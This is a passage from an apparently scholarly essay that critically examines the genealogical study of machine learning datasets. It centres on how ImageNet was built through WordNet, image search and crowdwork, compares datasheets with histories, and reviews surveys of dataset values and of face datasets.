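Benchmarks do something similar for a whole research community, whose members come to regard a better score as progress itself. Benchmarks also resemble the fruit flies used in genetics, which laboratories prefer because they are cheap, simple and easy to handle. In *Sorting Things Out*, a study of classification systems, Bowker and Star (1999) note that relying on a few specially bred species limited how biologists could frame their questions. Denton and colleagues see the same danger in machine learning, where a convenient dataset can stand in for a far more complicated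 task.

The remaining role is in industry. Researchers move between universities and companies and take their methods with them. Companies hold much more data than any public dataset contains, but Denton and colleagues write that researchers rarely treat the two as different in anything but scale.

*Lines of Sight* (Hanna, Denton and colleagues, 2020), a magazine article by most of the same team, uses a road death to illustrate the stakes. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a dark road. Its sensors had detected an object six seconds earlier, but the software cycled through "bicycle", "vehicle" and "other" without recognising her as a pedestrian about to cross the car's path. Hanna and colleagues note that test data with few jaywalkers would give a misleading estimate of how such a car performs, but they do not know what Uber's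 test data contained. The accident investigators they quote reported that the software "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians", which suggests a design decision at least as much as a poor benchmark.

Some of the claims about infrastructure are easier to check than others. A reader can open UTKFace and see how it defines gender, but to find out how far public datasets shape commercial products, a researcher would need company records that outsiders rarely get to read.

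### How datasets fade from view, and how to reverse it

Bowker and Star describe naturalization as a trajectory in which the more familiar an object becomes to a community, the less its members remember of how it arose. Someone looking for a light switch wonders where it is, not how electric lighting came about. The process may remain incomplete, and it happens within particular communities. The same dataset can be a routine download for a researcher and a day's work for an annotator, and it may appall a person who finds her own photograph in it. Crawford and Paglen, a media scholar and an artist, came to ImageNet from outside the community that used it routinely, which may be why its list of insults struck them so strongly.

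Denton and colleagues argue that datasets have become naturalized, citing as evidence a standard textbook on deep learning that contains little about making data. They add that researchers who publish new datasets under-report their decisions, and that the field gives little credit for making datasets. This is better evidence that dataset creation is neglected than that it has been forgotten, since people can forget only what they once knew. In their 2021 article, they acknowledge that poor documentation can hide the conditions of a dataset's creation from the start.

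Historians can recover a decision that nobody wrote down only if it left other traces. Two researchers were able to reconstruct the making of MNIST because the original NIST images still existed. Bowker and Star write that the decisions behind many nineteenth-century technical standards are "forever lost to the historical record".

As a remedy, Denton and colleagues adopt infrastructural inversion, Bowker's term for looking closely at arrangements that people are too used to to notice. Inversion also changes how events are explained, by giving these arrangements some of the credit that usually goes to heroic individuals or social movements. Bowker and Star borrow an example from the sociologist Howard Becker. Concerts last about three hours, and ticket takers, parking attendants, unions and theatre owners all plan around that length. A composer can write an eight-hour piece, but staging it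 means rearranging everything else at great expense, so such performances are rare for a reason that a historian who studied only composers' tastes would miss.

For ImageNet, an inversion would shift attention from the talent of its creators to WordNet, image search and the crowdwork platform. To establish that these were causes of ImageNet, the historian has to list them and also show that without them the creators would have built something different, or nothing.

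The last step, from seeing choices to contesting them, is the weakest part of the argument for the people pictured in a dataset. Denton and colleagues take from Mulligan and colleagues (2019) the warning that transparency achieves little if nobody can change the system they now see into. A history can help by showing which alternatives people had and who chose among them, but it doesn't give anyone the power to change those choices. A woman who learns that her label came from WordNet still depends on ImageNet's creators to remove her picture. In their abstract, Denton and colleagues promise new ways to contest the data to "other researchers encountering the data", who can at least build or pick another dataset.

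### Four questions and their evidence

The programme has four questions, each of which needs a different kind of evidence: how creators describe and justify their decisions, in what conditions they made a benchmark, how the benchmark gained authority, and how people in the field work with data today.

Denton and colleagues would look for the creators' reasons by reading the dataset as a text, together with its documentation and the articles that announced it. They cite Geiger and colleagues, who studied more than a hundred articles that analysed Twitter data and found no consistent practice in reporting how people had labelled the data. Denton's team had begun a similar analysis of computer vision datasets to learn which creators treated data as a subject worth research and which treated it as a necessary by-product. Such documents record the reasons creators chose to make public, often with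 reviewers in mind, and their actual reasons may have been different.

The team would study a handful of authoritative datasets in depth and interview their creators and others who worked on them to learn about the conditions of creation. Letters, grant applications and drafts would be valuable too, since hindsight can shape what people say in interviews years later. Denton and colleagues compare datasets with the HeLa cell line, which scientists grew from cells that doctors took in 1951 from Henrietta Lacks, a Black woman with cancer, without her knowledge or consent. The comparison is a strong one to make about photographs, but it shows how a research material can circulate for decades after everyone has forgotten the person it came from.

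The question about authority arises because good results do not guarantee adoption. Following the sociologist Bruno Latour, Denton and colleagues hold that scientists must get a new tool through sceptical tests and persuade others that using it is in their own interest. They also cite Joan Fujimura's finding that molecular biology spread through cancer research partly by a bandwagon effect, and suggest that something similar may have happened with deep learning and its most popular datasets. The evidence would come from citation patterns, networks of institutions and the habits of researchers. Citations can show when and where a benchmark spread, but not always why, since a scholar may cite ImageNet out of conviction or because reviewers expect it.

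Authority also affects who can do research. After ImageNet, the field turned to methods that need computing power and specialised hardware, which Denton and colleagues say only large technology companies and major research universities can obtain.

Studying present work practices calls for ethnography, in which researchers spend long periods watching people at work, because much of what shapes a dataset is negotiation that leaves no archival record. Denton and colleagues proposed sites such as Stanford and Berkeley, the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, and the Montreal laboratory MILA. An observer at these sites would see the people who order labels but few of the annotators who supply them. Andrew Smart, who was on the original team, later worked with Wang and colleagues on *Discipline and Label* (2024), a genealogy of data annotation that reports that most annotators work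 in countries of the Global South.

The ethnography comes last in the programme, as a supplement to three kinds of historical study. It should come first under Garland's rule that a genealogist starts from a diagnosis of the present.

### Is the difference from archaeology one of method?

In the 2021 article, the team calls both Foucault's archaeology and Crawford and Paglen's version crucial to its own work but "insufficient for denaturalizing and challenging data infrastructure". It objects to the two for different reasons. The team says Foucault's archaeology marks the limits of what people in a given period could say, do or think, whereas genealogy places knowledge within relations of power. This is close to the usual objection to archaeology.

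In the team's reading, Crawford and Paglen look for hidden assumptions, motives and values, and promise that exposing these will make it possible to remove the bias from a dataset's categories and labels. The team replies that a history must also cover material conditions, such as crowdwork platforms and the demands of academic publishing and funding, and follow strategies whose effects the people involved did not intend. It must also weigh assumptions against one another, because some affect the dataset more than others. A creator's view of what a picture means can determine the categories, while an annotator's can at most determine whether one image is included.

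The part about removing bias is unfair, since Crawford and Paglen deny that anyone can build training data from a neutral standpoint. They also consider history, asking near the start of their essay, "how did we get here?" They quote Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, on the aim to "map out the entire world of objects", a phrase the 2021 article also quotes. They report that crowdworkers sorted an average of 50 images a minute.

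However, they connect datasets with older practices mainly by resemblance. They link today's face datasets to the nineteenth-century work of Francis Galton, who made composite pictures of criminals, and Cesare Lombroso, who measured skulls. But they do not trace any line of teachers, textbooks or borrowed categories from those men to the researchers in Tennessee or at IBM. A genealogy in Foucault's sense needs such a line, as when he followed solitary confinement from monasteries into English prison reform. The two teams' methods would therefore differ even if both had read the same documents.

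The two studies of ImageNet differ largely because they used different sources. Crawford and Paglen worked mostly from the dataset's categories and images. The 2021 article analyses fifteen texts, including research papers, slides, recorded talks, a news report and a blog post. Ten are by or about ImageNet's creators, and five are by other researchers. None is by an annotator, because the historical record contains hardly any such texts, and the article draws on no new interviews or archives.

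The team also treats the creators "less as biographical beings" than as points where several ways of thinking meet, much as Foucault did with authors in his archaeologies. Many of the article's findings are about assumptions, for example that everyone sees a picture the same way. Smart and colleagues later wrote that earlier genealogical work on ImageNet had "focused on excavating assumptions", which is how Crawford and Paglen described their own project.

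If Crawford and Paglen had examined Li's talks with their usual questions, they would probably have found many of the same assumptions. The 2021 article goes furthest beyond their work where it traces events, such as the labelling methods that ImageNet's creators tried and abandoned. The genealogical method is therefore easier to see in the 2020 programme than in its first application. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog classify both teams' work as social and political history, while noting that the teams draw on Foucault in different ways.

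An archaeological study can also look beyond the contents of a classification. Bowker and Star started from Foucault's archaeology and went to Geneva to read the World Health Organization's archives on the International Classification of Diseases. They were looking for the history of a standard. Where one might have expected growing agreement, they found a tangle of competing schemes that they could not have discovered by reading the finished list of diseases.

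### Standards as a goal

Denton and colleagues openly depart from Foucault. In their 2021 article they write that their genealogy is "not an amoral endeavor" and that it should produce technical standards, which people can contest in turn. "Amoral" is a harsh word for Foucault's work, since he took his question from prisoners' revolts, but he did end his book on the prison without proposing a better penal code. In 2020, Denton and colleagues had said that they wanted to give practitioners a framework for questioning each stage of their work before they gather any data. They also wanted creators to publish their aims and methods with every dataset.

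A standard would give practitioners something to apply to their daily technical work. Grzejdziak-Zdziarski and Loog, who surveyed more than forty historical works on machine learning, conclude that social and political histories often fail to attract practitioners, partly because these readers find nothing in them that they can apply.

But a standard succeeds when people follow it without much thought, which is what genealogy is supposed to disrupt. According to Bowker and Star, standards are hard and expensive to change once people depend on them, and nothing guarantees that the best one wins. A successful standard for documenting datasets would itself become infrastructure, and its users would in time forget the reasons for its headings. The team therefore proposes keeping the standard open to challenge. This seems feasible, since officials have revised the International Classification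 of Diseases roughly every ten years since the 1890s while doctors went on using it, though its history also suggests that regular revision doesn't necessarily bring agreement.

Another difficulty is that a dataset's history does not supply a standard for judging it. A historian may establish that ImageNet's creators chose crowdwork because it was fast and cheap without establishing what a fair wage would be. Bowker and Star, who declare a moral agenda of their own, hold that every category favours some point of view and silences another. They consider this unavoidable and not bad in itself. If they are right, showing that a category embodies somebody's values is not enough to show that anything is wrong with it.

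Denton and colleagues ask for datasets "aligned with ethical principles and values" without listing the principles, though their other aims imply some of them. They warn that collecting more data from groups already under heavy surveillance can be another form of domination. They also want researchers to "study up", which means examining people with power over data instead of the people the data describe. The team started with these commitments, which may well be right, rather than deriving them from the history.

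### Genealogies and datasheets

When Denton and colleagues called for better documentation, they had in mind a 2018 proposal by Timnit Gebru and colleagues that every dataset should come with a datasheet. Hanna and Denton later worked at Google on a team that Gebru co-led. A datasheet describes what a dataset contains, why and how its creators collected it, which uses they recommend and what ethical issues it raises (Ciston, 2025). A provenance record lists only where the items came from and what people have done to them since.

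*The "Collections as ML Data" Checklist for Machine Learning & Cultural Heritage* (2022) names several uses for such documents. Creators can check that they have complied with privacy law and research ethics rules, developers can learn how to use the dataset, and the public can learn about it. People whose data are in the dataset can use the document to seek redress. These documents are often modeled on food nutrition labels.

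Gebru and colleagues also hoped that writing a datasheet would make creators reflect on "any underlying assumptions". But creators can record only the assumptions they notice. In a datasheet for ImageNet, they would surely have stated that the categories came from WordNet and that crowdworkers had checked the images. They would have been much less likely to explain why a database of English nouns seemed a good guide to everything that can be photographed, because people rarely explain choices that seem obvious to them. A genealogist would try to find out why the choice seemed obvious by looking at earlier datasets, abandoned plans, and the tools and money available at the time.

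Creators normally write a datasheet when they release a dataset, before anyone knows how people will use it. Researchers made JAFFE a benchmark despite the warning in its README file. To explain why, a historian has to study the people who adopted the dataset as well as those who made it.

In *Lines of Sight*, Hanna and colleagues propose a list of questions to replace the narrow focus on bias. A candid datasheet could answer several of them, such as who collected the data and for what purpose, whether the people in it know and can withdraw, and what the annotators earned. A genealogy would address how the dataset emerged and which agendas governed its production. Neither document can settle the final question, whether a dataset serves the many or the few, because it requires a political judgement.

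For many purposes, a datasheet is a better tool than a genealogy. A developer choosing a dataset needs to know about consent and coverage but doesn't need the history of WordNet. A full datasheet for MNIST would also have made its later reconstruction unnecessary. Smart and colleagues argue that people can truly understand a phenomenon only if they understand its origins. This goes too far if it means that every problem with a dataset needs a genealogy. Still, datasheets will be useful to future genealogists because they show what creators thought they had to justify and what they left out.

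## The history of ImageNet read through its creators' texts

ImageNet's creators have talked more openly about how they made their dataset than many researchers in computer vision, and Denton, Hanna and their colleagues praise them for it in *On the genealogy of machine learning datasets*. Without that openness, the team would have had little to study. The earliest of the fifteen texts they studied is a 2004 paper by Fei-Fei Li on learning from a few examples, and the latest is a talk Li gave in 2019 for ImageNet's tenth anniversary.

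The team reads these texts using critical discourse analysis, a method associated with the British linguist Norman Fairclough. An analyst looks for what writers take for granted, which can show in the words they choose and in what they see no need to explain. The analyst then asks which institutions and working practices depend on the unstated idea. For ImageNet, the team identifies three themes: the drive to accumulate data, the assumption that a picture's meaning is self-evident, and the invisibility of the people who labelled the pictures.

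### From a word to an assumption

The word "accuracy" shows how the method works. In *ImageNet*, the paper that announced the dataset, Deng, Dong and colleagues (2009) explain why they needed people to check pictures from the web: "The average accuracy of image search results from the Internet is around 10%." The genealogists ask what this sentence assumes, whereas most readers would just take it to mean that nine in ten of the pictures are useless. Accuracy is a proportion of right answers, so every picture must already have a right answer. On this assumption, whether a photograph shows a whippet is settled before anyone looks at it, and the person who looks only finds out.

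A single word is weak evidence, so the team looks for the same idea elsewhere. Deng and colleagues describe the workers' job as verifying candidate images. They gave the workers a definition and a link to Wikipedia, but no rules for interpreting a doubtful picture. The team also finds little in the papers to justify matching English nouns with photographs, and takes this as a sign that the creators thought the match obvious. Finally, the team connects the idea to labour. If the answer is already in the picture, anyone who can see can report it, workers are interchangeable, and it makes sense to hire whoever is quick and cheap.

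The 2009 paper supports only part of this reading. The creators took the figure of 10 per cent from the researchers who had built Tiny Images, an earlier dataset of web pictures. This supports the team's case about the field, where the wording was evidently common, but makes the figure weaker evidence about ImageNet's creators in particular. The creators also had a separate group of people check a sample of the finished categories, which gave an accuracy of 99.7 per cent. In practice, accuracy meant that two groups of people agreed, and a researcher can use the word in that sense without holding any theory of what pictures mean.

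The creators also knew that people see pictures differently. Deng and colleagues report the answers of six workers asked whether each of three pictures showed a Burmese cat. The workers split three to three on one picture and four to two on another, and agreed only on the third. The creators therefore asked for more votes in harder categories. They had at least ten workers vote on each picture in a first sample from a category, then used these votes to calculate how likely a picture was to belong in the category, given any pattern of answers. A single "yes" gave a probability of 0.85 for "cat" but 0.69 for "Burmese cat". Three "yes" votes out of three gave 0.99 and 0.90. For the remaining pictures, they collected votes until the probability passed a threshold. The team described this process as majority rule, which leaves out the adjustment for each category's difficulty.

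In some categories no picture received a majority of votes, and the creators concluded that such concepts were hard to illustrate. They did not think the match between images and concepts was self-evident, writing that whether images can illustrate a concept is "much more complex than one would expect at first".

Deng and colleagues put disagreement down to workers' mistakes, to workers who ignored the instructions, or to subtle and confusing categories. They don't consider that two careful people might look at the same picture and reasonably name it differently. This hardly matters for a Burmese cat, since a breeder could settle the question. Much the same was true of everything in ImageNet when they wrote the 2009 paper, which describes 3.2 million images in twelve branches: mammals, birds, fish, reptiles, amphibians, vehicles, furniture, musical instruments, geological formations, tools,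 flowers and fruit. Luccioni and Crawford (2024), in *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, date the people categories to the original 2009 version, but the 2009 paper lists no "person" branch, so the creators must have added it later. The assumption behind "accuracy", that each image has one correct label, probably did little damage until they applied it to nouns such as "snob".

### Three plans for labelling

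The team also traces ImageNet's origins. Li was a junior professor at Princeton when she met Christiane Fellbaum, a linguist who worked on WordNet. Fellbaum told her about an abandoned project to find one picture for every concept in WordNet. According to Hanna and colleagues, the project had failed because of its size, and Li took over its planned name, ImageNet. She wanted hundreds of pictures for each concept instead of one. Senior colleagues advised her against it. Her applications for federal funding failed, and reviewers commented that the proposal's only redeeming feature was that she was a woman.

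According to the acknowledgements in the 2009 paper, Fei-Fei Li had research grants from Microsoft and Google, and her co-author Kai Li had grants from the US National Science Foundation, Google, Intel, Microsoft and Yahoo. A history of ImageNet focused on institutions needs to cover these companies at least as much as the rejected applications.

To get more pictures from the search engines, the creators often added a word from the parent category, searching for "whippet dog" as well as "whippet". They also translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch and Italian using WordNets in those languages. After removing duplicates, they had more than 10,000 candidate pictures per concept on average. Hanna and colleagues report that Li later described scripts that used changing internet addresses to get around websites' defences against bulk downloading. The supply of pictures therefore depended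 partly on how weak those defences were.

Someone then had to check the candidates, and the first plan was to pay undergraduates. The sum behind the estimate of 19 years appears in a set of slides by Fei-Fei and Deng (2017), in *Where have we been?* (Li publishes with her given name last). They assumed 40,000 concepts, 10,000 candidates for each, three people per picture and a speed of two pictures a second:

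40,000 × 10,000 × 3 ÷ 2 = 600,000,000 seconds, or about 19 years.

The total on the slide has one zero too many, but the figure of 19 years is right. It assumes one person working around the clock, while the slide allows for between a hundred and a thousand people working in parallel. The total comes to about 167,000 hours, which a hundred students working forty hours a week could have finished in about 42 weeks, so the task was less hopeless than the 19 years suggest. The real obstacle was wages, which fits the team's statement that the creators gave up on students because of cost.

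The second plan was for an algorithm to do much of the sorting. Fei-Fei and Deng give a good reason for dropping it: "Machine-generated datasets can only match the best algorithms of the time." They wanted labels good enough to test and improve such algorithms, and an algorithm's own labels would have built its errors into the test. There also seems to be evidence of the plan from the time, because the 2009 paper cites a 2008 article by Li, Deng and two others on an "active learning" approach to building datasets, in which a program chooses the examples that people should label. Machines still had a large part in the final procedure, since workers could accept only pictures that search engines had returned.

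The third plan was Mechanical Turk, which Amazon had opened in 2005. Li has called it a "godsend", though Deng and colleagues cite earlier researchers in her field who had already used it to label pictures. Between 2007 and 2010, the 49,000 workers did the labeling that the creators could not afford to have students do.

Deng and colleagues also discuss collecting labels through an online game, in which the labellers would have chosen the words themselves. Two players saw the same picture and tried to type the same words without seeing each other's answers. Players in a hurry mostly typed "bird", seldom "sparrow" or "vertebrate", and a word like "bank" could mean a river's edge or a financial institution. The creators wanted pictures at every level of WordNet, so they asked workers to say yes or no to a category chosen in advance, which solved both problems. This choice also shows that the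 creators knew people don't name things WordNet's way on their own.

Hanna and colleagues argue that ImageNet depended on three technologies, WordNet, image search and crowdwork, and they call the present course of AI "just one possible path among many". A comparison with Tiny Images suggests that crowdwork did the most to make ImageNet a different kind of dataset. Tiny Images was also built by sending WordNet's nouns to search engines, and by 2008 it held 80 million very small pictures. ImageNet's use of WordNet therefore may not have depended on one conversation with Fellbaum, since another group had also combined WordNet with image search. But Tiny Images lacked people to check the results, and Deng and colleagues put its share of clean images at 10 to 25 per cent.

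### More data, and the "ImageNet of x"

In the early 2000s Li worked on programs that learn from a few examples. She later said this was out of necessity, because the web had few pictures and digital cameras were expensive. PASCAL VOC, ImageNet's main predecessor, had 20 categories and 19,737 images. The 2017 slides describe ImageNet as a deliberate change of focus from modelling to data, "Lots of data". In 2009 the creators hoped to have around 50 million images within two years, but they ended up with about 14 million.

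The team bases its first theme, accumulation, mainly on what happened after 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues at the University of Toronto won the ImageNet contest with a neural network. The network had 60 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and the team thinks such a network would have been inconceivable with smaller image datasets. Within a few years, researchers were writing papers on the "unreasonable effectiveness" of data, and Google had assembled JFT-300, an internal dataset of 300 million images whose origin its creators described only vaguely.

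Other fields wanted an ImageNet of their own. A slide by Fei-Fei and Deng on the "ImageNet of x" lists SpaceNet, ShapeNet, MusicNet, EventNet, ActivityNet and Medical ImageNet. A 2018 blog post announced that the "ImageNet moment" had arrived for language processing. MusicNet and ShapeNet descend from ImageNet in different ways. MusicNet's creators took over the idea of a large annotated collection, using more than a million labels to mark the timing of every note in 330 classical recordings. ShapeNet's creators also took over the source of ImageNet's categories, WordNet, which they used to arrange their three-dimensional models.

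The team calls the belief in ever more data an "ideological formation", a set of moral beliefs and claims about knowledge that a community agrees on. The belief could still be correct, even if it suits companies that own a lot of data. Fei-Fei and Deng quote the Google researchers behind JFT-300, who found that performance on vision tasks rose by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in training data.

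The team is more persuasive about how the belief affects arguments over fairness. In 2020 a program meant to reconstruct faces from pixelated images turned a picture of Barack Obama into a white man's face. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, blamed the data. Timnit Gebru replied that the harms of such systems go well beyond what better data collection can fix. If a shortage of data were the whole problem, only the companies that already hold the most data could fix it.

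Fei-Fei and Deng list the return of neural networks and researchers' limited use of the WordNet hierarchy among ImageNet's "unexpected outcomes". Deng and colleagues had called that hierarchy WordNet's main asset and had built a classifier to exploit it. Most later researchers ignored the hierarchy and trained on about a million of the images, but the categories it had supplied remained. This illustrates Foucault's point that a thing's present use cannot explain how it emerged.

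In 2009 Deng and colleagues tested a simple recognition method on hand-cleaned and uncleaned candidate images and found that cleaning helped. In 2016 Li co-wrote a paper reporting very good results from web images without carefully made labels. The two experiments used different methods and tasks, so the second doesn't refute the first. But it suggests that paying for so many human judgements was sensible for the algorithms of 2009, and that a team starting a few years later might have chosen otherwise.

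### Seeing at a glance

The team's second theme is that the creators treated meaning as self-evident. It bases this on Li's talks and on the word "accuracy". In 2012 Li pointed out that whole brain regions deal with objects and that young children recognise tens of thousands of categories without explicit teaching. She also showed a student's description of a picture seen for a fraction of a second and remarked, to laughter, that the student was "not special". The team infers that Li thinks everybody sees in the same way, whatever their life and circumstances. It contrasts this with ImageNet's contents, where images labelled "trout" show fishing trophies and images labelled "lobster" show dinner. Those labels may all be correct, but a model trained on them learns what the people who take photos do with trout and lobsters.

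The student's description came from an experiment that Malevé's doctoral thesis, *Algorithms of Vision* (2021), puts at the centre of ImageNet's history. For *What do we perceive in a glance of a real-world scene?*, Fei-Fei, Iyer and colleagues (2007) showed 90 greyscale photographs to 22 students at the California Institute of Technology. Each photograph stayed on the screen for between 27 and 500 milliseconds before a patterned image replaced it. The students then typed what they had seen, with no time limit. Five other people checked the 1,980 descriptions against a list of 105 attributes, such as "building" or "animate object", and marked each mention of an attribute as accurate or inaccurate.

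Malevé argues that the way people label large datasets strongly resembles this laboratory arrangement. Someone sits before a screen, sees a photograph very briefly, and gives an answer that others fit into a taxonomy. He borrows the idea of an apparatus from the philosopher of science Karen Barad, for whom an instrument helps to bring about what it measures. On this view, a 27-millisecond perception depends on a machine, because only a machine can isolate so short a moment of ordinary looking. Malevé tested the arrangement with his own versions of the experiment, in which groups of people described each picture aloud together instead of typing alone, as the students at Caltech had.

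Resemblance alone is weak evidence of descent, but here there is stronger evidence. Fei-Fei and colleagues submitted their paper on the experiment in December 2005, before Li took up ImageNet in early 2007. Li went on using the experiment to teach students what computer vision aims to do. Malevé reports that in 2016 Li and others drew on it explicitly in a study that sped up crowdworkers by showing them images faster. The connection is closer still in the 2017 slides, where the creators call their plan to hire undergraduates "The Psychophysics Experiment", after the study of how physical stimuli relate to perception. A note beside the assumed speed of two images a second gives the length of one eye fixation as about 200 milliseconds. The creators were therefore already taking the length of a glance into account before they settled on Mechanical Turk.

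It explains less about what happened on the platform, because workers paid by the task have a reason to hurry regardless of what their employer believes about vision. Crawford and Paglen also report an average of 50 images a minute, which is less than half the speed in the students' calculation.

The two arrangements also allowed different kinds of answers. Fei-Fei and colleagues let the students write freely, and one sample answer on the instruction screen included the words "I really cannot tell much". ImageNet workers could only accept or reject a noun someone else had supplied. ImageNet's creators kept the quick look but dropped the free description, which was what had made the experiment interesting.

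Malevé's way of reaching the second theme seems sounder than the team's. The team infers a belief about all human vision from a remark that made an audience laugh, whereas Malevé starts from a procedure, with a screen, a clock and a list of attributes, whose details anyone can check in the published method. The subjects were 22 English-speaking students at one university, so those details also show that the experiment could establish little about people in general.

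### The workers and the jokes about them

The third theme, invisible labour, rests largely on what the creators leave out. They do not say what they paid, which countries supplied the most workers or who the workers were. The team regards this silence as structural because it follows from the assumption that everyone sees alike. On that assumption, it doesn't matter who is looking, and nothing about the workers is worth recording.

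The rest of the evidence includes slides from 2010. On one, ImageNet's creators ask whether they are "exploiting chained prisoners", next to clip art of a tired prisoner with a ball and chain. They respond with figures credited to Panos Ipeirotis of New York University, which show that most workers also had a full-time job and most earned less than 100 dollars a week on the platform. Another slide puts the ImageNet logo on a graph of investors' optimism as it recovers from the financial crisis. The team studying ImageNet recognises this as a joke but still reads it as implying that ImageNet, and crowdwork generally, had driven the recovery.

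Jokes are poor evidence of what people believe, and no one in the audience can have thought that a set of labelled pictures had revived the economy. The prisoner slide is more useful because it shows that by 2010 the creators knew the objection to crowdwork and expected a light answer to satisfy their colleagues. It is also evidence of what computer vision researchers could laugh off at the time, which is a proper subject for discourse analysis. But the slide is hard to reconcile with the idea that the workers were invisible, because the creators could not have joked about workers they had failed to notice.

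"Anonymous" would describe the workers better than "invisible". Li has called Amazon Mechanical Turk a godsend, and the creators have called its workers heroes. The 2017 slides end with the names of 34 contributors, friends and advisers, followed by a single entry for "49k Amazon Mechanical Turk Workers". The article is right that the creators did not name the workers individually, but they did thank them as a group. The texts leave out the work itself, including the pay, the hours, and what happened when a requester rejected a worker's answers.

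### Li as witness and as "discursive figure"

The team treats the creators as "discursive figures" rather than individuals, so the article never becomes a case against Li. But the team also relies on Li as an ordinary witness. The meeting with Fellbaum, the discouraging colleagues and the failed grant applications come from her later accounts, given in talks or reported in a 2017 news story. None of them appears in the 2009 paper, which mentions Fellbaum only for her book on WordNet. The accuracy of Li's memory hardly matters when the team reads a talk for its assumptions, but it matters a great deal when the team uses the same talk as evidence of events.

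ImageNet was famous by 2017, and people often recount a success as a struggle with a happy ending. The slides' account, called "The Untold History," describes two failures followed by a godsend. That pattern doesn't make the account wrong, and the 2008 article on active learning supports part of it. Interviews with Fellbaum, Deng and Kai Li could have tested the rest, since all three were in a position to confirm or correct it. Fei-Fei Li's 2023 memoir appeared too late for the genealogical study and is also retrospective. The grant reviews, the ImageNet team's emails from 2007 and the Mechanical Turk payment records would be better evidence.

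The choice of texts is also a problem. The team says it left out texts by annotators because they are scarce and because it wanted texts with institutional weight. But the article cites research on Turkopticon, a tool Mechanical Turk workers use to review the people who hire them, so some workers were certainly writing at the time. More seriously, a team that reads only what prominent researchers published is likely to find the workers missing, whatever part they played in the project. The finding that the workers are missing from the creators' texts is sound, but it cannot show how the workers understood the pictures or whether they thought the task required no judgement.

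### One label, two explanations

ImageNet labels a photograph of a young woman on a beach towel "kleptomaniac." Crawford and Paglen could see from the dataset alone that the label attributes to a stranger a disorder that no such picture could show.

Their reading explains the harm but can mislead readers about how it came about. If ImageNet's creators handled people as they had handled animals and vehicles, nobody looked at the woman and decided that she was a kleptomaniac. The creators set out to cover most of WordNet's 80,000 noun concepts, and "kleptomaniac" was one of them. A program sent the word to search engines, and one of them returned the photograph, perhaps because the word appeared near it on a web page. By the time workers saw the photograph, it was already one of the candidates for that label. They were given a definition and asked whether the photograph fitted it, and the label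 stayed because enough of them said yes.

The procedure in the 2009 paper was supposed to identify categories that pictures could not illustrate, because workers would fail to agree on them. Yet "kleptomaniac" was still included. One likely reason is that the score measured only agreement, so it could not distinguish pictures that most workers had recognised from pictures that most had accepted without scrutiny. The test that gave 99.7 per cent would not have revealed this either, since the creators ran it on mammals and vehicles.

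The creators' texts do not show how many people voted on the photograph, what they were thinking or whether anyone on the team read the name of the class. The history alone also cannot show that the label is wrong, because a photograph labelled "whippet" went through the same search, the same kind of vote and the same score, and nothing is wrong with that label.

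## Counts of stated values and reuse across many datasets

The history of ImageNet can't show whether other creators also left their annotators' pay out of their papers, or whether researchers often use datasets for purposes other than the ones they were made for. Finding out requires asking the same questions about many datasets and counting the answers. Three members of the team that proposed the genealogy, Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Alex Hanna and Emily Denton, published counts of this kind in 2021. The details of their coding matter because they had already argued for much of what they counted.

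### Values that creators state and omit

Scheuerman, Hanna and Denton (2021), in *Do Datasets Have Politics?*, compiled a list of about 500 computer vision datasets and sampled 114 publications, covering 113 datasets for a range of tasks. They coded 95 variables, some of which record plain facts about the text, such as whether the creators mention ethics review, what they paid annotators, who the annotators were, and whether the dataset has a permanent identifier. They also read the papers for themes and concluded that creators favour four values at the expense of four others.

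Dataset creators put efficiency before care when they report how fast and cheaply they gathered data but say little about the people who labelled it or appear in it. They put universality before context when they try to represent the visual world in general instead of one place or use. They put impartiality before position when they present labels as facts anyone would see and don't describe the people who chose them. They put model work before data work when they write at length about algorithms and neglect the upkeep of the data.

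ImageNet fits this pattern on efficiency, universality and impartiality, which suggests that its creators shared the habits of their field. The exception is the preference for model work, because they had deliberately moved their effort from models to data.

The evidence that creators neglected one value in each pair is largely that their papers don't mention it. If creators praise the speed of crowdwork and never mention the workers' welfare, Scheuerman and colleagues treat care as a "silenced" value. This is a sound inference about the creators only if those who did care would probably have said so. Suppose that 50 of 100 teams paid their annotators fairly, and that five of those 50 mentioned it. Of the 95 teams that didn't mention fair pay, 45 still paid fairly. The omission would therefore lower the estimated chance that a team paid fairly only from 50 per cent to 47.

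A coder who read only ImageNet's 2009 paper would record that it does not mention crowdworkers' pay, although the creators' slides from 2010 show that they knew about the objection to crowdwork.

The inference works better for the discipline than for individuals, and the paper's subtitle refers to "disciplinary values". If reviewers repeatedly accept papers that don't mention pay, the field doesn't require authors to report it, whatever each author privately thought. But the phrase "at the expense of" implies a trade-off that a count can't establish, because a team might work quickly and treat people well, or do neither.

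The team doesn't report how often two coders agreed. This matters mainly for the themes, since two careful readers could easily disagree about whether a sentence expresses universality. It hardly matters for a variable such as ethics review, which a paper either mentions or doesn't.

### Face datasets since the 1970s

A survey covering several decades can also show whether such habits have changed. *About Face* (Raji and Fried, 2021) surveys 133 datasets of still face photographs, which were made between 1976 and 2019 and together contain 145 million images. It divides the history of face recognition into four periods.

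In the first period, up to 1995, most researchers had to recruit people and photograph them under controlled lighting. The second began in 1996 with FERET, a US government database that cost $6.5 million and took 15 photography sessions over three years. The third began in 2007 with Labeled Faces in the Wild, which had over 13,000 pictures from the web. The last began in 2014 with DeepFace, a neural network that Facebook trained on four million images of its users. Other researchers then wanted millions of images too, and the average dataset grew from about 2,000 images in the first period to 2.6 million in the last.

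Dataset creators who held photography sessions often reported that the people pictured had agreed to take part. For example, the report on a US government test in 2000 describes unpaid volunteers who had been told the test's purpose. Later creators took faces from Google, Flickr and YouTube, or set up cameras in a café, on a campus or in a public square. One team searched Google for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to add children to Labeled Faces in the Wild. Raji and Fried argue that creators could no longer manage consent once they collected images on this scale.

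That account is plausible, but Raji and Fried describe consent in words like "often" and "rarely" and never count it, so their survey doesn't show what share of datasets had consent in any period. Their own examples also complicate the account. In 1964 Woodrow Bledsoe, whom they credit with the first attempt at computer face recognition, used a book of police mugshots and had funding from an undisclosed intelligence agency. Government testers later used visa photographs of Mexican applicants. Governments had been using pictures of people who had little choice from the start, so the move away from consent happened mainly among academic researchers.

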